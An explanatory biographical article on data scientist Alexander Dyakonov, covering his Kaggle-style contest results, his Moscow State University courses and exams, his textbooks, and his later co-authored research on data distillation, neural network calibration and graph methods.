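A high finish is strong evidence that a method worked on one set of data, because the entrant could not see the answers. Doing well with brain signals, cash withdrawals and Greek newspapers is also unlikely to be luck. But the list above probably makes his record look better than it was, because biographies and slides tend to include contests that went well. Dyakonov may have entered others where he finished much lower.

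Contests also leave out much of a data scientist's work. The organisers have already chosen the problem, collected the data and decided how to measure success, and their measure may be a poor substitute for what users want. The organisers of the lecture contest acknowledged that recommendations of new lectures should generally be judged by surveys of user satisfaction. Dyakonov's correction for time online improved his score by favouring lectures that had had longer to collect views, whether or not viewers would have liked them more.

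Contests also don't usually test a model in use, where data keep changing and somebody has to notice when predictions go wrong. *The BCI Competition III*, the organisers' overview of a brain-signal contest, notes that many algorithms gave impressive results on recorded data, but that their value in live use was harder to judge. Dyakonov's lecture recommender was at least fast enough for use. After an hour of data preparation, it produced 5,704 lists in 17.3 seconds on a desktop computer. Šmuc and colleagues included the organisers' view that several methods from the lecture contest could significantly improve the site's recommendations of new lectures with modest computing resources.

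## What has he taught, and what has he researched since?

Dyakonov taught both subjects he worked on, the algebra of classifiers and practical data analysis. His best-known course, PZAD, was on practical data analysis and attracted at least one student from another university. His later research was mostly in machine learning, and all his publications listed in dblp and Math-Net.Ru from 2017 onwards have co-authors.

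### Courses at Moscow State University

The ВМК МГУ faculty biography, probably written around 2010, lists two lecture courses he taught to third-year students: "Applied Algebra", a subject that usually includes finite fields and error-correcting codes, and "Algorithms, Models, Algebras", which was evidently closer to his own theorems. He also taught third-year seminars in applied algebra and a computing practical, and offered bachelor's students a special course called "Applied Data Analysis". At a Russian university, a special course (спецкурс) is outside the core curriculum, and lecturers often use it to teach their own research area.

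At the university's branch in Kazakhstan, he lectured on "Mathematical Foundations of Forecasting Theory" to several study groups of fourth-year students together.

Dyakonov's "Introduction to Machine Learning" was a special course for first- and second-year students, according to its GitHub page. He also put materials for a deep-learning course online. SourcePulse's *DL by Dyakonov*, an automated summary of those materials, lists image-recognition networks, transformers (the design behind today's language models), image generators and speech recognition among the course's topics. Some lectures lack video or slides. Outside Moscow State, HSE University lists two lectures by him in its own deep-learning course.

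### PZAD, the practical course

PZAD matches the initials of Прикладные задачи анализа данных ("Applied Problems of Data Analysis"), a course Dyakonov wrote a programme for in 2018 or later, though the programme doesn't use the abbreviation. The course had existed for years by then, so the details below may not fit earlier versions.

The programme, published by ВМК МГУ, is for students who already know probability, statistics and machine learning at bachelor's level. It consists of 28 hours of lectures, 28 of practical classes and 36 of home study. Students begin with software (Matlab, Python and R) and mathematical tools such as error measures and fuzzy sets, in which an object can partly belong to a set. They then study applied topics, including text, social networks and random forests, which combine many decision trees, and finish with the algebraic approach.

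Much of the material comes from contests. The exam topics include LENKOR, the method Dyakonov used in a contest to recommend video lectures, and the contest itself is also one of the cases. Other cases are detecting insults, judging photographs from their metadata and predicting which grants will succeed. In one sample project, students get the dates of supermarket customers' visits up to 31 March 2015 and predict when each customer will next visit. The task closely resembles the 2011 dunnhumby contest. Students write the program in Python, submit predictions to Kaggle's platform for classroom contests and are scored on the share of dates they get right. They must also write a report and prepare a presentation, which an ordinary contest would not require.

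The exam is more mathematical. In one sample question, an algorithm must give the same answer a, between 0 and 1, for every object. The error is (1 − a)² if the object belongs to the class and a if it doesn't, and a share p of objects belong. The expected error is therefore:

p(1 − a)² + (1 − p)a

Setting the derivative to zero gives a = 1 − (1 − p)/(2p), or a = 0 when p is one third or less. If 40% of objects belong to the class, the best constant answer is 0.25, not 0.4. Contest entrants face the same problem whenever the organisers choose an unusual measure, because their actual probability estimate may not score best.

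Dyakonov graded by penalty points, giving none for a perfect assignment and ten for a missing one. A total of up to 10 gave a provisional "excellent", up to 20 "good" and up to 30 "satisfactory". The written exam could then raise the mark by one or two grades, depending on how many problems the student solved, so a student with weak coursework could still finish with a top mark.

Moscow State University also has a programme for a bachelor's version of the course, taught in the sixth semester, with 36 hours of lectures, 36 of seminars and 72 of independent work. No author is listed on the programme. Applied problems take up 16 of the 36 lecture hours, compared with 8 of 28 in the master's version, and Matlab is no longer on the topic list.

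### Guschin's testimony

Alexander Guschin was a student at the Moscow Institute of Physics and Technology, not at Moscow State. In 2015 he finished second among 3,514 teams in a Kaggle contest to classify a retailer's products. He told Kaggle that Dyakonov used to teach PZAD every autumn and that the course "gave me very good basis" in practical problems. He credited his own institute and Konstantin Vorontsov for his theoretical grounding.

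Guschin's winning method combined many models by stacking, and he warned readers never to underestimate nearest neighbours. PZAD covered both techniques, so the course may well have shaped his approach, but they were common in contests and he could have learned them elsewhere. In a later interview about his career, DataTalks.Club's *From Kaggle Grandmaster to Production ML*, he talked about the time he had put into contests and about weekly meetings where Moscow competitors compared solutions, but didn't mention Dyakonov. Thanks from one successful student are good evidence that the course helped him, but weak evidence of what other students got from it.

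Guschin later became a teacher himself. Harbour.Space's *Alexander Guschin* describes him as Industrial Head of Machine Learning at Central University, where he has worked since August 2024. Dyakonov was head of data science there in May 2024, but it is unclear whether they overlapped. Guschin told DataTalks.Club that his students build and deploy programs that detect bots in conversations. One leaderboard ranks the programs on prediction quality, and another ranks them on technical measures that ordinary prediction contests leave out, such as uptime and response time.

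### Textbooks

Dyakonov's first textbook, *Algebra over Estimation Algorithms* (2006), covers the theory behind his doctorate in 72 pages. In 2010 he published two books for the department's computing practical. The first is a 133-page guide to Matlab and the data-analysis programs WEKA and RapidMiner, and the second is a 164-page book on logic games and learning from examples.

The bachelor's programme for applied data analysis lists all three books as main reading, while the master's version lists the algebra text as supplementary. Both programmes date from 2018 or later, so students were learning Python from lectures while their set books covered software from 2010. Data-analysis tools change quickly, so a guide to particular programs goes out of date much faster than a book on the algebra. Newer material was available online in the deep-learning collection. Math-Net.Ru also links to a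 personal website.

### Research with co-authors from 2017

The first machine-learning paper that dblp lists from this period is "Anomaly Detection in Mechanisms Using Machine Learning" (2017), which he wrote in Russian with Anastasia Golovina. Machinery breakdowns are rare, so there may be too few examples to train an ordinary classifier. A common solution is to learn what normal operation looks like and flag departures from it.

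In 2019 Dyakonov and Sergey Ivanov wrote a survey, *Modern Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error, from rewards rather than correct answers. The survey's references range from a 1992 paper on Q-learning, one of the field's older methods, to work on programs that learned Atari games, chess and shogi by playing them. They also include an essay arguing that deep reinforcement learning did not work yet, and a paper on proximal policy optimization, an algorithm that later became a standard tool for training chatbots on human feedback.

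### Distilling a table

Data distillation replaces a training set with a much smaller artificial one, with the aim that a model trained on it should do about as well as one trained on the real data. This could save time when training many models on the same data. Earlier researchers had distilled MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, into ten images, one per digit, and trained a network on them to nearly its usual accuracy. Medvedev and D'yakonov (2020), in *New Properties of the Data Distillation Method When Working With Tabular Data*, applied the same algorithm to a table of data.

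The algorithm treats the artificial data as something to be learned. In its simplest form, a network with random starting weights θ₀ takes one training step on the artificial objects x̃:

θ₁ = θ₀ − η∇l(x̃, θ₀)

Here l is the loss (the measure of error), ∇l is its gradient, and η is the learning rate, which sets the step size. The algorithm then measures the loss of the new weights θ₁ on the real data and adjusts both x̃ and η to reduce that loss, averaged over many random starts.

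As a toy example, suppose a model has a single weight θ, its loss on a number x is (θ − x)², and the real data are 1, 2 and 6. The best weight is their mean, 3. Training on one artificial number, 3, with a learning rate of 0.5 moves the weight to 3 in a single step from any starting point. With a learning rate of 0.1, the step would cover only a fifth of the distance. The artificial data and the learning rate therefore have to suit each other, which becomes a problem when someone wants to reuse the data for a different model.

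Medvedev and Dyakonov used 1,500 objects with two features and two classes, and kept a third of them for testing. They trained three networks, with one, two and four layers. The one-layer network can separate the classes only with a straight line. They distilled the 1,000 training objects into 320 artificial ones and trained each network on these in five passes.

The one- and two-layer networks did better on the artificial data than on the real data, while the four-layer network did slightly worse. The improvement is surprising at first, since the artificial data contained no information that was missing from the real data. Medvedev and D'yakonov suggested that the artificial data acted as extra parameters, which the algorithm had tuned to suit the network. The two-layer network learned a more complicated boundary from the artificial data than it had from the real data.

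The drawback of tuning is that data made for one network may not suit another. The worst result came from a four-layer network trained on data distilled for a two-layer network. To address this, the researchers both distilled the data using all three networks at once and trained the new networks for longer, with three ways of setting the learning rate. The table gives the average accuracy on the test objects, in per cent.

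| Learning rates | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Ordinary schedule, ignoring the learned rates | 85.1 | 97.0 | 98.6 |
| Learned rates, repeating all five passes | 86.2 | 94.1 | 98.4 |
| Learned rates, repeating only the last pass | 85.8 | 89.7 | 96.5 |

All three networks benefited from the artificial objects. The two larger ones did best with the ordinary schedule rather than the learning rates that came with the objects, although its lead for the four-layer network is far too small to mean much.

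Each distillation needed 480,000 forward passes through a network and kept 200 copies of the model in memory, one for each training step. Thirty distillations took four hours, or about eight minutes each, while ordinary training on the real data took a few minutes in total. For a table this small, distillation could be worthwhile only for someone who planned to train a great many networks. The experiment used only one dataset, which had two features, while a business table may have hundreds. The researchers also apparently chose some settings based on accuracy on the test objects, which tends to inflate the final figures slightly.

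In *Learning to Generate Synthetic Training Data using Gradient Matching and Implicit Differentiation* (2022), first presented at a conference in 2021, they addressed the amount of computation required. A "teacher" produces artificial objects for a "student" network. Gradient matching adjusts the objects so that they push the student's weights in nearly the same direction as real data would. This takes much less computation, because the algorithm can compare the two directions as it goes and doesn't have to trace each object's effect back through the whole of training.

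Newer work has tested distillation on many more tables, and simpler methods have performed well. *On Learning Representations for Tabular Data Distillation* (2025) compares gradient matching with k-means, a decades-old way of grouping similar objects, on ten datasets. K-means did better on seven, worse on two and the same on one. However, the comparison used a nearest-neighbours classifier, while gradient matching is designed for neural networks.

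### Calibrating neural networks

A classifier usually gives a confidence with each answer. If it is calibrated, that confidence can be read as a probability, so about 90% of the patients it declares healthy with 90% confidence are healthy. *Calibration of Neural Networks* (Vasilev and D'yakonov, 2023) surveys ways of measuring and improving calibration and compares them on image classifiers. Ruslan Vasilev did the work in 2020–2021 as third-year coursework at Moscow State, under Dyakonov's supervision. Calibration was also an exam topic in Dyakonov's practical course.

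The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). One sorts the predictions into bins by confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and actual accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, giving fuller bins more weight:

ECE = Σ (nₘ/n) · |Aₘ − Cₘ|

Here nₘ of the n predictions fall in bin m, Aₘ is their accuracy and Cₘ is their average confidence. Suppose a network labels 60 images with 90% confidence and gets 48 right, then labels 40 with 70% confidence and gets 28 right. The gap between confidence and accuracy is 10 points for the first group and zero for the second, so the ECE is 6%.

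ECE is an imperfect measure because it depends on the number of bins and takes into account only the class the network chose, although a stricter definition of calibration requires the probabilities of all the classes to be right. A low ECE also doesn't make a classifier useful. If two classes are equally common, a classifier that always answers "50%" is perfectly calibrated but can't tell them apart. Vasilev and Dyakonov therefore also used measures that reflect accuracy, including the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the predicted probabilities and the true labels.

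The simplest correction is temperature scaling, which divides all of a network's raw scores by one number, T, before they are converted to probabilities. T is chosen using images kept out of training. With two classes and raw scores of 2 and 0, the network's confidence is 88%. Dividing by T = 2 lowers it to 73%. The accuracy doesn't change because the classes stay in the same order.

More flexible corrections can go wrong. Matrix scaling recombines all the scores, and for 100 classes it has 10,100 parameters. On CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 classes, Vasilev and D'yakonov had only 5,000 images to fit them. The method overfitted and reduced accuracy on every dataset except CIFAR-10, which has ten classes and needs only 110 parameters. Histogram binning, which replaces every confidence in a bin with one corrected value, often gave the lowest ECE on CIFAR-10 but changed the probabilities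 too much when there were many classes. Temperature scaling was safer, though not always best. Isotonic regression, which maps old confidences to new ones with a rising step function, had the best Brier score in many cases.

One can also change the training itself. Ordinary training uses cross-entropy, a penalty that keeps shrinking as the network becomes more certain of answers it already gets right. Focal loss multiplies this penalty by (1 − a)^γ, where a is the probability given to the correct class. With γ = 3 and a = 0.9, only a thousandth of the penalty remains, so raising 90% towards 100% reduces the loss very little. Label smoothing instead changes the targets. With ten classes and 5% smoothing, the target for the correct class is 95.5% rather than 100%.

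Vasilev and Dyakonov measured networks that other researchers had already trained in these ways. Some of their ECE results, in per cent, were:

| Images and network | Cross-entropy | Focal loss, γ = 3 | Label smoothing, 5% |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| CIFAR-10, DenseNet121 | 4.53 | 1.68 | 1.65 |
| CIFAR-10, Wide-ResNet-26-10 | 3.25 | 1.98 | 4.33 |
| CIFAR-100, DenseNet121 | 20.90 | 4.49 | 13.27 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet110 | 19.76 | 9.22 | 11.44 |
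| CIFAR-100, ResNet50 | 18.14 | 4.99 | 8.15 |

Focal loss helped in every row, and most on CIFAR-100, where ordinary networks were badly overconfident. Label smoothing was less reliable and made one network worse. But all the images were photographs, and those used to correct the networks came from the same collections as those used to test them. A hospital that buys a new scanner can't count on the temperature it set for images from the old one. Since then much calibration research has turned to large language models, which answer in free text and so often have no fixed list of classes to give probabilities for.

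### The papers of 2023

Math-Net.Ru lists three more papers from 2023. With Vasilev, Dyakonov compared loss functions for deep metric learning, in which a network learns to place similar objects close together. This newer method resembles the estimation algorithms he began with, since both can classify an object by its similarity to known ones, but in metric learning the network learns the measure of similarity from examples.

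The second paper, written with P. D. Shtykov, is about building and drawing a single graph from a collection of dialogues. Such a graph can show, for instance, which requests call-centre customers usually make after a greeting and where their conversations tend to end.

In the third, written with A. V. Medvedev (not the Dmitry Medvedev of the distillation papers), Dyakonov returned to tables. It is about efficiently training graph neural networks, which pass information between linked objects. A table has no links to begin with, so you have to create them, for example by connecting similar rows. This can be slow when the table has many rows and columns.

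Neither Math-Net.Ru nor dblp lists anything he published after 2023. But dblp's list dates from April 2024 and Math-Net.Ru's from about the same year, so both lists would miss most of what he may have published since.
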